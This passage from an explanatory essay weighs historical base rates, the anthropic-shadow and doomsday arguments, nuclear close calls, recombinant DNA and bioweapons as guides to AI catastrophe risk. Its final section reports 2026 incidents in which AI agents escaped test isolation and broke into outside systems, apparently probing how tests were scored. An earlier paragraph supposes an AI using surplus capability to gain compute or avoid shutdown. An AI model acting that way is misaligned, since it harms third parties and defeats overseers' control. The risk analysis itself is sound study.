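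None of the 11 events killed as much as 10% of humanity, so the lower rate is an extrapolation. Steinhardt noticed that, among events that killed more than 1%, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so a disaster ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. His full list does include two events that killed more than 10%, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, half the rate he extrapolated, which is fairly close for such a small count.

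The same rule fails when extended to extinction. It predicts that a disaster that killed everyone would be a hundredth as common as one that killed 1% of humanity, with a yearly rate of 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving 200,000 years. Either very deadly events are rarer than the rule predicts, or the danger has risen recently.

Other curves give very different estimates. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks, and obtained astronomically low yearly chances that either would cause extinction. All such extrapolations go far beyond the worst war on record. They also assume that future wars will resemble past ones, so they could be useless if a weapon changed how people fight.

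The historical figures are also uncertain. Steinhardt says many death tolls are guesswork and that writers probably recorded recent disasters more completely than older ones, which would make the estimated rate for earlier periods too low. The last event on his list ended in 1945. Better food production may have made famine permanently rarer, but the absence of such disasters since then is weak evidence that the overall rate has fallen, because even at 2% a year there would be about a one-in-five chance of going 80 years without one.

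Steinhardt draws two opposing lessons for AI. None of the many powerful technologies that have appeared since 1500 directly caused a disaster on this scale, which he says should lower the prior for AI. (He counts the world wars as wars, although industrial weapons did much of the killing.) However, epidemics spread because organisms copy themselves and adapt, and wars are so destructive because large groups of people coordinate. AI systems can be copied, can adapt to new data and could learn to coordinate, a combination he finds in almost no earlier technology.

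He therefore estimates a 15% chance of a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years. Five of those percentage points come from his historical count of disasters, and the other 10 are the risk he judges AI will add, so a critic can accept the count and still reject two-thirds of the estimate.

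## Whether survivors can trust a record of survival

Estimates of extinction risk based on humanity's long survival rely on a record that only survivors could have made. Some researchers conclude that such a record understates the risk, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could raise their upper bounds. Others think survivors can use the record much as they would any other.

### The anthropic shadow

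Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, named the problem after the past catastrophes that no observer could find in their own history, because there would be no observer. In their simplest model, a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption has a probability P of occurring in some period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

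PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption occurs on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 quiet planets. Of the 550 planets with historians, only 50 have an eruption in their records, or about 9%, although the true chance was 50%. Dividing P by that share gives

(1 − P + PQ) / Q,

which is 5.5 in this case. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter, because it measures how far survivors would underestimate the danger if they took the frequency in their records as the true chance.

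The ratio rises as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. It is about 50 if Q, the probability that humanity survives the catastrophe, is 0.01, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

The same formula gives almost no correction for disasters that nearly always leave survivors. If Q is 0.999, the ratio is 1.0005. Steinhardt's list of wars, famines and epidemics therefore needs hardly any adjustment, even for someone who accepts the whole argument. A reader raised this problem with *We live in the luckiest timeline*, an online post about survivorship bias. The reader objected that the post's examples could hardly have caused extinction, since a germ that killed everyone would have had to reach many isolated populations and defeat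 every immune system.

Ćirković and colleagues think the bias matters most for dangers known mainly from the Earth's own record, such as supervolcanoes. If an asteroid 100 kilometers across had struck within the past million years, nobody would be here to measure its crater, so the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these asteroids are rare. Astronomers can partly avoid the problem by searching the sky for asteroids, which would be there whether or not one had hit the Earth.

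### What the dispute changes

Suppose two theories about a deadly danger are equally likely at first. One puts the risk of extinction at 1/2 per period and the other at 1/10. People then survive three periods, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125, under the first theory and 0.9³, or 0.729, under the second. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the high-risk theory falls to

0.125 / (0.125 + 0.729) ≈ 15%.

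Someone who thinks survivors learn nothing from having survived would leave the probability of the high-risk theory at 50% and expect a 30% risk in the next period. The first person, who treats survival as evidence, would expect a 16% risk. After ten safe periods, the first person would have almost ruled out the high-risk theory, while the second would still give it a 50% chance.

Physicists faced a version of this choice when some people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth by making the vacuum collapse into a different state. Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider can produce have been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody could have survived such a collapse to report it.

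Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom looked for evidence that did not depend on the Earth's survival. If such collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a collapse reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the big bang, and they inferred with 95% confidence that collapses are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas thinks they could have used the universe's survival directly, which gives a bound of 4.5 billion years. The two bounds differ by less than a factor of two here, and both are reassuring.

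Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and argues that if humanity has been lucky, a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and an unexpectedly small human action could set it off. His example is runaway global warming. He thinks the shadow shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years if people did not trigger the catastrophe themselves. A reader who rejects the shadow loses this reason to expect an overdue catastrophe but may find others in climate science.

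### Why Thomas thinks the two effects cancel

Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on a planet with supervolcanoes. Jack knows how deadly an eruption is but not how often one occurs, so he counts the eruptions in the geological record. Ćirković and colleagues seem to think that the true rate is probably well above the rate his count suggests. Thomas replies that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that the two rates are close, just as he could be confident of a coin's chance of heads after tossing it many times and counting the heads.

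Thomas accepts that survivors tend to find quiet histories. He objects that surviving for a long time is also evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, and that this evidence exactly offsets the bias in the count.

In a numerical example of the cancellation, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods. The table compares true eruption rates of 1 in 2 and 1 in 11 per period.

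| | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 11 | Rate favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 281 |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 72 |

The anthropic shadow is the factor of 3.9 in favor of the higher rate. Survival itself favors the lower rate by a factor of 281, so together they favor the lower rate by 281/3.9, or 72. Jack would have reached the same 72 if eruptions had been harmless, because people have the same 10% chance of surviving one eruption whichever rate is true. Someone who considers only the anthropic shadow will conclude that eruptions are much more common than the record suggests.

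The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming a known rate and calculating what record survivors would typically find, but Jack needs to infer the rate from the record. Thomas compares the mistake of using the factor for that inference to base-rate neglect in medicine, where someone interprets a test result without considering how likely the patient was to have the disease beforehand.

He also explains why the shadow seems so convincing. A woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, so she cannot learn from her catch how many small ones live in the pond. But if the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, and that knowledge can be useful even though her catch could not have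 been different.

To test whether Jack's position is special, Thomas adds Jill, who lives on Mars, would have been alive whatever happened on Earth, and knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history. Jill can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. The only relevant thing Jack knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", and Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill lowers her probability for the high-risk theory to 15% after three safe periods, Jack should too.

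Thomas makes a similar objection to the selection models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They took it as given that humans had at some point become capable of science, and then asked what the length of our history added to the evidence about extinction rates. He replies that if a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, it has to survive that long first, so the fact that it developed science is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. On his analysis, their correction disappears and the uncorrected bound stands.

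### What each side has to assume about observers

Before Thomas's paper appeared, Toby Crisford made much the same argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagined a planet where catastrophes sometimes turn the sky permanently green instead of killing anyone. People who still see a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average, but once they have counted the catastrophes, the color of the sky adds no further evidence. Anyone who thinks extinction is different has to explain what about observers makes it different.

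One possible reason to discount a record of survival is that people should treat their own existence as certain, since they could never have observed anything else. Crisford tests this by imagining two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If the player learned nothing from surviving, swapping guns before the second round would make no difference. But a player who swaps has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because one of the shots must come from the dangerous gun, while a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance. Jonas Moss, who had defended the assumption in the comments, conceded that he was treating survival as certain when learning from it but not when deciding what to do, and withdrew his argument.

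A better defense of the anthropic shadow starts from the possibility that life exists on a vast number of planets. With enough planets, somebody was bound to survive, so learning that somebody did is no evidence about the odds. The same is true of hearing that somebody won a lottery with millions of players. But we know more specifically that *we* survived, and a person who wins a lottery with unknown odds does have some reason to think the odds were good.

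Crisford finds that people can get around this only by regarding themselves as a random draw from all the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. (Philosophers also call such a group a reference class, although it consists of observers, not past cases.) The assumption is hard to apply outside a simple model, because "the same point" could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet formed or 100,000 years after its inhabitants began to speak. Bostrom argued in his book *Anthropic Bias* that such reasoning deserves trust only if its conclusion doesn't depend heavily on which group of observers one chooses. The argument he published with Ćirković and Sandberg probably doesn't meet that standard.

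These assumptions lead to different answers in the three-period example. The figures below assume that every period has the same number of people.

| Assumption | Probability of the high-risk theory |
|---|---|
| Survival is evidence like any other | 15% |
| People are likelier to exist in worlds with more observers (the self-indication assumption) | 15% |
| People are a random draw from everyone who ever lives | 15% to 46%, depending on how many planets have life and how long it could last |
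| People are a random draw from observers at the same stage, across many planets | 50% |
| Each person's existence is certain | 50% |

Thomas takes the first position, arguing that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many people a coin toss would bring into existence, though he expects other philosophers to dispute this. In the online discussion of Thomas's paper, the commenter trammell argued that the figures above 15% for a random draw from everyone come from the doomsday argument, a separate and older argument about humanity's place in time, rather than from the anthropic shadow.

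Scott Alexander asked in the same discussion how Thomas could explain why we live on a habitable planet when most planets probably can't support life. If observers overestimate how common good conditions are, it seems they should also underestimate how common disasters are. The reply was that Earth's history shows that Earth is friendly to life, with a suitable atmosphere and few deadly eruptions, but shows very little about other planets. Survivors who used their own history to judge the danger on other planets would underestimate it, but humanity's risk depends on conditions on Earth.

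### The jar game

Will Howard raised a different objection, about decisions. In his game, a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back. A red ball kills the player, and a green one leads to the next round. After some number of rounds, the game master offers a choice between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. Jack plays every round for real. Jill sees the same draws in practice rounds and risks death only in the final round.

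Howard set the true chance of red at 20%, so the fixed 10% was the better choice. Jill would see plenty of red balls and choose the fixed 10%. Any Jack who reached the final choice would have seen only green balls, so he would decide the jar was safe and draw again. Howard concluded that Jack should ignore his long run of green balls and stick with his starting estimate.

Lukas Finnveden asked how Jack and Jill could have reason to choose differently if they had the same beliefs about the next ball and the same preferences. Howard then wrote a simulation and changed his mind. He had considered only dangerous jars in his example, but a player doesn't know which kind of jar is in use and has to consider the safer ones too.

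Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 25% red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 5%. After ten draws, about 56 of the first group and 599 of the second are alive. If all 655 draw again, about 44 will die, or 6.7%, which is better than the fixed 10%. The 56 with dangerous jars are making a mistake by drawing again, but none of them can know it. Survivors are still right to follow Bayes's rule, because most of them have the safer jars.

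Another commenter, quila, reached the same advice without changing the probabilities. In quila's approach, a player considers how much good a choice would do in each possible world and gives more weight to worlds where the player is more likely to be alive to make it. In the earlier example, the weights would be 0.125 and 0.729, the same numbers that produce the 15%.

### Whether failed apocalypses are any comfort

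*Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, responds to Ryan Briggs's point that people have often predicted the end of the world, or its total upheaval by gods, and have always been wrong as far as anyone knows. A quick reply, based on the anthropic shadow, is that survivors could only have found that such predictions had failed. Another post, *We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, says that people who find past escapes reassuring are wearing "alive-tinted glasses".

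If Thomas is right, this reply goes too far. Suppose people made twenty separate predictions of extinction, and one theory gives each a 10% chance of coming true while another gives each 1%. Humanity's chance of surviving all twenty would be 12% under the first theory and 82% under the second. Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should, after humanity survives, give the first a probability of 13%. Their estimate of the chance that the next such prediction comes true should fall from 5.5% to about 2.2%, so the failed predictions are somewhat reassuring.

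How far the record of failed predictions applies to AI depends on whether the prediction of AI catastrophe resembles the earlier ones. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* mentions the obvious reply that modern arguments about existential risk are more sophisticated than the old ones. Defenders of Hubinger can make that reply without a theory of observer selection, but they have to show that the modern arguments are better.

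### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter, the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed the doomsday argument, which treats humanity's position in history as evidence that its future will be short. This conclusion is the opposite of the one that a long record of survival suggests.

*What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, also by Crisford, explains it with a bucket that contains either 10 numbered balls or 1,000,000. Someone draws a ball at random, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing it is 1 in 10 if the bucket holds 10 balls and 1 in 1,000,000 if it holds 1,000,000, so the bucket is now far more likely to hold 10. People alive today can treat their place in the order of human births as such a number. About 60 billion people came before them, which would be surprisingly few if many trillions were still to come.

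The argument can turn a small probability of early extinction into a large one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that only 120 billion people will ever live and a 99% chance that 60 trillion will. A person drawn at random is 500 times as likely to have any given birth number up to 120 billion in the smaller population as in the larger one. Multiplying the odds of the smaller population by 500 raises its probability from 1% to 83%.

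Gott's version uses time instead of births and needs no starting estimate. If we are equally likely to be living at any point in humanity's lifetime, the chance that it ends within the next f years is f divided by the sum of f and the years already past. For a species 200,000 years old, that gives 1 in 20,000 for the next decade, far below Hubinger's 10%. Applying the same formula to births, with 60 billion in the past and about 1.3 billion in the next ten years, gives about 2%, roughly 400 times the estimate based on years.

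The main objection to the doomsday argument is that nobody drew us at random from all humans, past and future. The argument depends on that very broad group, and people who compare themselves only with others alive today learn nothing from their birth number about how many will follow. Bostrom rejects the argument on this ground, and Crisford rejects the anthropic shadow for the same reason, although the shadow depends on an unusually narrow group. The self-indication assumption also removes the doomsday effect, because a population 500 times as large offers 500 times as many chances to exist, which cancels the factor of 500. But it has the awkward consequence of favoring theories with more people before anyone has looked at other evidence.

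### Dangers that people have actually faced

People on both sides of the dispute doubt that old records can settle how large the risk from new technology is. Ćirković and colleagues say man-made hazards are generally difficult to learn about from deep history, and Thomas says there is little evidence to use when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

A safe past is no evidence against a danger that did not exist yet. If the danger in the three-period example were still to come, the probability of the high-risk theory would stay at 50%, or rise above it for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument.

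Colliders are a rare exception. Cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years, so the Earth had already faced the danger before anyone built a collider. Advanced AI has no such natural counterpart. People have lived with existing AI systems for a few years, but Hubinger called the risk from those systems low, so both he and his critics would have expected no catastrophe from them.

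## Case histories of nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies

Critics who want a record of man-made dangers usually turn to nuclear weapons, because humanity's long survival before AI existed is no evidence about how dangerous AI is. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although several have kept them ready to launch for most of that time. These critics argue that if people have managed to live with nuclear weapons, they can probably manage to live with AI.

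### The argument from nuclear weapons

Gavin (2020) points out in *How Dangerous* that no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, even though the bombs have become far more destructive, eight more countries have acquired them, and nuclear-armed states have gone through many crises and some wars. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) notes that many people at the start of the nuclear age expected a nuclear war soon unless governments banned the weapons or put them under international control.

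The most thorough version is Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* (2010), written long before his essay on AI. Besides the absence of war, Mueller points out that forecasters were also wrong to say the bomb would spread quickly. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might be able to build one by 1964. Three years later the Defense Department gave him a list of 20 candidates, including Norway, Switzerland and Canada. Only China, Israel and India went on to get the bomb.

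China is Mueller's best case. Mao Zedong had said that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would become socialist. The head of the CIA warned that a Chinese bomb would make nuclear war "almost inevitable" without a stronger Western alliance, and officials in Washington considered bombing China's nuclear facilities. Robert Johnson, at the State Department, disagreed. He wrote that China wanted the bomb to deter attacks and win respect, and would avoid rash military action. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and behaved much as he had predicted. Johnson took the inside view, arguing from China's interests and its past caution, so the episode also shows that a close look at a frightening case can be reassuring.

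Scholars disagree about why no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and their explanations have different implications for AI. Many credit deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis for the idea that nuclear war is unlikely because everyone expects it to be terrible. It also cites Nina Tannenwald's work on the nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons is unacceptable.

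Mueller thinks nuclear weapons did little to prevent another world war, because the great powers did not want one anyway. In his view, most governments decided against building a bomb because it was "dangerous, distasteful, costly, and likely to rile the neighbors". He gives efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only modest credit.

Deterrence works on leaders who want to survive and know who would strike back, and it is unclear whether either condition would hold for an AI system. The nuclear taboo developed after two bombs had destroyed two cities, which showed people the harm without ending civilization. Mueller's explanation is the hardest to apply to AI. If countries left the bomb alone because it was expensive and useless, their restraint is a poor guide to a technology on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect to profit.

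### What 81 quiet years can rule out

The formula that gave a limit on natural extinction risk also works here. If the yearly risk of nuclear use in war is a constant μ, the chance of 81 years without any is e^(−81μ). That chance is one in ten when

μ = ln(10) / 81 ≈ 2.8% a year.

| Yearly risk of nuclear use in war | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2.8% | 10% |
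| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The nuclear record is long enough to refute the most frightening forecasts. Mueller quotes a scientist who told people in 1974 to expect a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. None has occurred since then. If such explosions happened once every five years on average, the chance of that would be about 1 in 33,000.

But the record is too short to show that the risk is small. It favors a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about two to one. Hellman, an engineer who studies the failure of deterrence, points out that at 1% a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war during an 85-year life. The chance would be 57%, compared with 8% at 0.1% a year.

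A considerable risk can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, a US Army office suggested in 1955 that a 1 in 125 chance per year of an atomic bomb going off by accident in the United States was acceptable. At that risk, the country would have had a better than even chance of reaching 2026 without such an explosion.

Freitas-Groff's formula for a record with no events gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year, which is roughly 6% over a decade. That isn't far below Hubinger's 10%, so a critic who wants a much lower figure for AI can't get it from the nuclear record alone. But the two outcomes differ in scale, since a single bomb dropped on a battlefield would end the 81-year record and kill far fewer people than an AI catastrophe.

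All these figures assume a constant risk. Gavin says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the danger may have fallen again when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. But anyone who thinks the risk changed in 1991 can't count the Cold War years as evidence about the new rate. That leaves only 35 years of evidence, which raises the one-in-ten limit from 2.8% to 6.6% a year. The claim that the danger has fallen therefore needs other evidence, such as better relations or better warning systems.

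### The close calls

There has never been a nuclear exchange, so incidents that nearly led to nuclear use provide more cases to study. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* lists 13 of them between 1962 and 2002 and concludes that the world has been lucky. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais 2017) examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and disaster was not close.

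The most famous incident took place during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba, where the US Navy was enforcing a blockade. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. The US had told the Soviet government about the practice charges, but nobody passed this on to the submarines. The captain of B-59, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach Moscow and thought war might have begun. According to Vadim Orlov, who was on board, Savitsky shouted, "We're going to blast them now!" Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders, and the submarine surfaced.

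A safeguard did help, because firing a nuclear torpedo from B-59 required three senior officers to agree. On the other three submarines, only the captain and the political officer had to agree. The outcome may not have depended on the luck of B-59 having the stricter rule, since Orlov said that its political officer also urged restraint. But this account relies heavily on one man's memory, and the failure to warn the submarines shows how easily a basic precaution can fail.

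Another incident in the same crisis looks more like luck. On 27 October Charles Maultsby, the pilot of an American spy plane, lost his way near the North Pole because the northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. He flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters chased him until they ran short of fuel. The two American fighters sent to escort him home carried nuclear-tipped missiles that a pilot could fire alone. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to safety. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later asked Kennedy whether Soviet forces might easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

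The false alarm of 9 November 1979 is better evidence for safeguards. Screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile strike because a training tape was running on the live warning system. Fighters took off and missile crews went on alert, but officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The system gave them independent ways to check, so they didn't need unusual courage or judgment.

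Cross-checking between warning sources gave less protection against false alarms in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who said that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the political situation. Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a tense week like the one in October 1962, intelligence would already have pointed to an attack, so one faulty sensor could have been enough to produce a high-confidence warning.

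In September 1983, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and radar would soon have failed to confirm the attack, so a launch would have required mistakes by several other people. Barrett and colleagues classify the incident as an alarm that never reached the stage at which leaders decide whether to fire. They know of only one that did, in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket and President Boris Yeltsin considered a response.

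Tertrais and Chatham House disagree in large part over whether to count a careful officer as part of the safeguards. Armed forces train and select such people, so their caution is not pure chance. Chatham House replies that these officers often had to break the rules to prevent a disaster, and it doubts that every future officer will do the same. A useful test is whether someone else in the same job would probably have acted the same way. That is clearly true of the 1979 alarm, but nobody knows whether it is true of B-59.

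The 13 incidents Chatham House lists are too few to show that the risk of nuclear use in each was low. If each had a 16% chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that none of them did. The list is also incomplete because, as Chatham House notes, the public knows little about incidents involving China or North Korea.

### A model of war by mistake

Barrett and colleagues tried to use such incidents to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war. They considered only inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches its missiles in response. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to occur together. A false signal would have to look convincing, officers would have to report it to the country's leaders, and the leaders would have to launch before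 anyone found the error.

They used American figures from 1977 to 1983 for the signals. The warning system then produced 43 to 255 minor alerts a year and either zero or two serious ones. They assumed that these rates still held three decades later and that the Soviet and Russian systems behaved like the American one. They put the yearly chance of a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis at 0 to 6%, with 2% the most likely value.

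In a preprint of the article, which differs from the published version, the model's average estimate of the yearly chance of inadvertent war is 2%, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1%. Keeping each country's missile submarines far from the other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to decide, lowers the median from 0.9% to 0.3%.

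The weakest part is the last step, the probability that a leader responds to a false alarm by launching. No leader has ever done so, so Barrett and colleagues started from a flat prior, which gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2) after n alarms without a launch. If the Norwegian rocket is the only alarm counted, the average is one in three. Someone who thinks that almost any president would wait for more evidence will find this far too high, and no existing record could settle the disagreement.

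The model also shows why close calls are hard to interpret. Assuming fewer serious false alarms lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because each alarm that officers dismissed was a chance for disaster but also evidence that officers dismiss false alarms.

Barrett and colleagues checked their result, an average risk of 2% a year, against the 37 years since 1975, when they assume the current systems came into use. This was a weak test, because that record rules out only a yearly risk above 8%. Hellman's estimate of about 1% a year, which he reached by a different method, gives some support, although Barrett and colleagues took their figures for crises from his work. Their 2% average is nearly twice the yearly rate implied by Hubinger's forecast, and it covers only part of the danger from nuclear weapons. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, a later paper by Baum,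 de Neufville and Barrett, includes 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start.

### Recombinant DNA

The critics' most encouraging example is recombinant DNA research, which began in the early 1970s when scientists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments, and they did. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could safely resume.

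They agreed to match the precautions to the danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into binding rules for the laboratories it funded.

Scientists then tested the fear. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus. The institutes began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. By then, bacteria with added genes were making human insulin for people with diabetes.

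Asilomar shows that researchers can pause, investigate and then loosen the rules as they learn more. But those researchers had two advantages that AI developers may lack. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and hardly any companies depended on it. The researchers could also test whether the bacteria were dangerous without risking a disaster. Developers test AI systems for dangerous behavior too, but a system might behave differently once it has more power or access, and giving it these in a test could itself be dangerous.

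### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a less reassuring example. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, signed it and then secretly expanded its program until tens of thousands of people worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox.

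In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The ban on biological weapons therefore failed to stop one of the world's most powerful countries for about twenty years, and outsiders could not prove the violation.

Even so, no government has fought a large biological war since 1945. The weapons are hard to aim, slow to act and liable to infect the side that uses them. They are also difficult to make. Mueller describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, scientists, a remote base and its own uranium mine. It failed to build a nuclear weapon, failed with biological ones, and then released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 12 people. The difficulty of making these weapons may therefore have protected people better than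 the treaty did, and that protection would weaken if AI systems could supply the missing skill.

### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 shows how wrong experts can be about their own invention. American scientists expected the hydrogen bomb, which they set off at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it exploded with the force of 15 million. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they thought only the lighter one would contribute much to the explosion. In the intense conditions inside the bomb, the heavier form also broke apart and produced more fuel.

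Radioactive fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test spread much further than the designers had planned for. It sickened people on inhabited islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that year. The designers had left an important reaction out of their calculation, even though they were among the best physicists in the world and had exploded a hydrogen device before.

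Critics can fairly point out that the mistake had limits, because the bomb held a fixed amount of fuel and the explosion stopped when conditions no longer supported it. People disagree about whether an error about AI would have a similar limit. If a system turned out to be two or three times as capable as its developers thought, it might use that ability to get more computing power or to avoid being shut down.

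### What made these dangers manageable

| Technology | What is scarce | Can it copy itself? | Does it have aims of its own? | Peaceful demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | No | No | None |
| Engineered bacteria | Skill, at first | Yes, if they survive outside the laboratory | No | Medicines |
| Biological weapons | Skill | Some can | No | None |
| Advanced AI | Specialized chips for training | Possibly, with access to computers | Disputed | Almost every industry |

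Scarce materials slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and AI development is limited in a somewhat similar way. Training the most capable systems takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centers that house them are hard to hide. Governments could in principle count chips much as inspectors account for uranium. The comparison fails once a model is trained, because anyone who obtains it can copy it at little expense, while a country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium.

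Nuclear weapons also spread slowly enough for people to learn from each stage. Four countries had them in 1963 and nine have them now. AI developers have been matching one another's systems within months, and some publish models that anyone can download.

The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be that a bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, and aboard B-59, the safe choice was to wait. Waiting would not be safe if an AI system were already acting against people's wishes. Skeptics answer that such systems have no desires and only carry out the tasks people give them. That is a good reply to the idea that a machine might hate humanity, but a system could also do great harm by carrying out a task in a way nobody intended.

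### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, had broken into other organizations' systems without authorization during tests of the agents' hacking skills. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

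These incidents can be read as accidents that people contained. Nobody died, the companies stopped the agents and published accounts of the incidents, and OpenAI paused some of its training while it improved its controls. The cause was also fairly ordinary, since the companies had asked their agents to hack and had not sealed off the tests properly. On this reading, the incidents resemble the NORAD training tape, an exercise that got into a live system and led to better precautions.

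Others see the AI incidents as precursors of something worse. When the NORAD tape misled people, they put forces on alert but checked the warning before firing anything, whereas the AI agents broke into other systems before anyone checked what they were doing. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had another escape in September, after it tightened its controls. Independent investigators thought the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That makes a hostile motive unlikely, but people worried about AI had predicted this kind of harm, in which a system pursues its task by means nobody approved.

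Barrett and colleagues could list the steps between a false alarm and a nuclear launch, but nobody can yet do the same for a break-in like this and an AI catastrophe, so it is impossible to say how close such incidents came to one. The incidents can still change an estimate of the risk through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely they are if advanced AI will prove catastrophic than if it will not. Someone who puts that ratio at two should raise a 1% estimate to about 2%, or a 10% estimate to about 18%. A critic who expected careless testing to cause break-ins either way has no reason to change their estimate.

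## Experiments and surveys on how people judge new and dreaded risks

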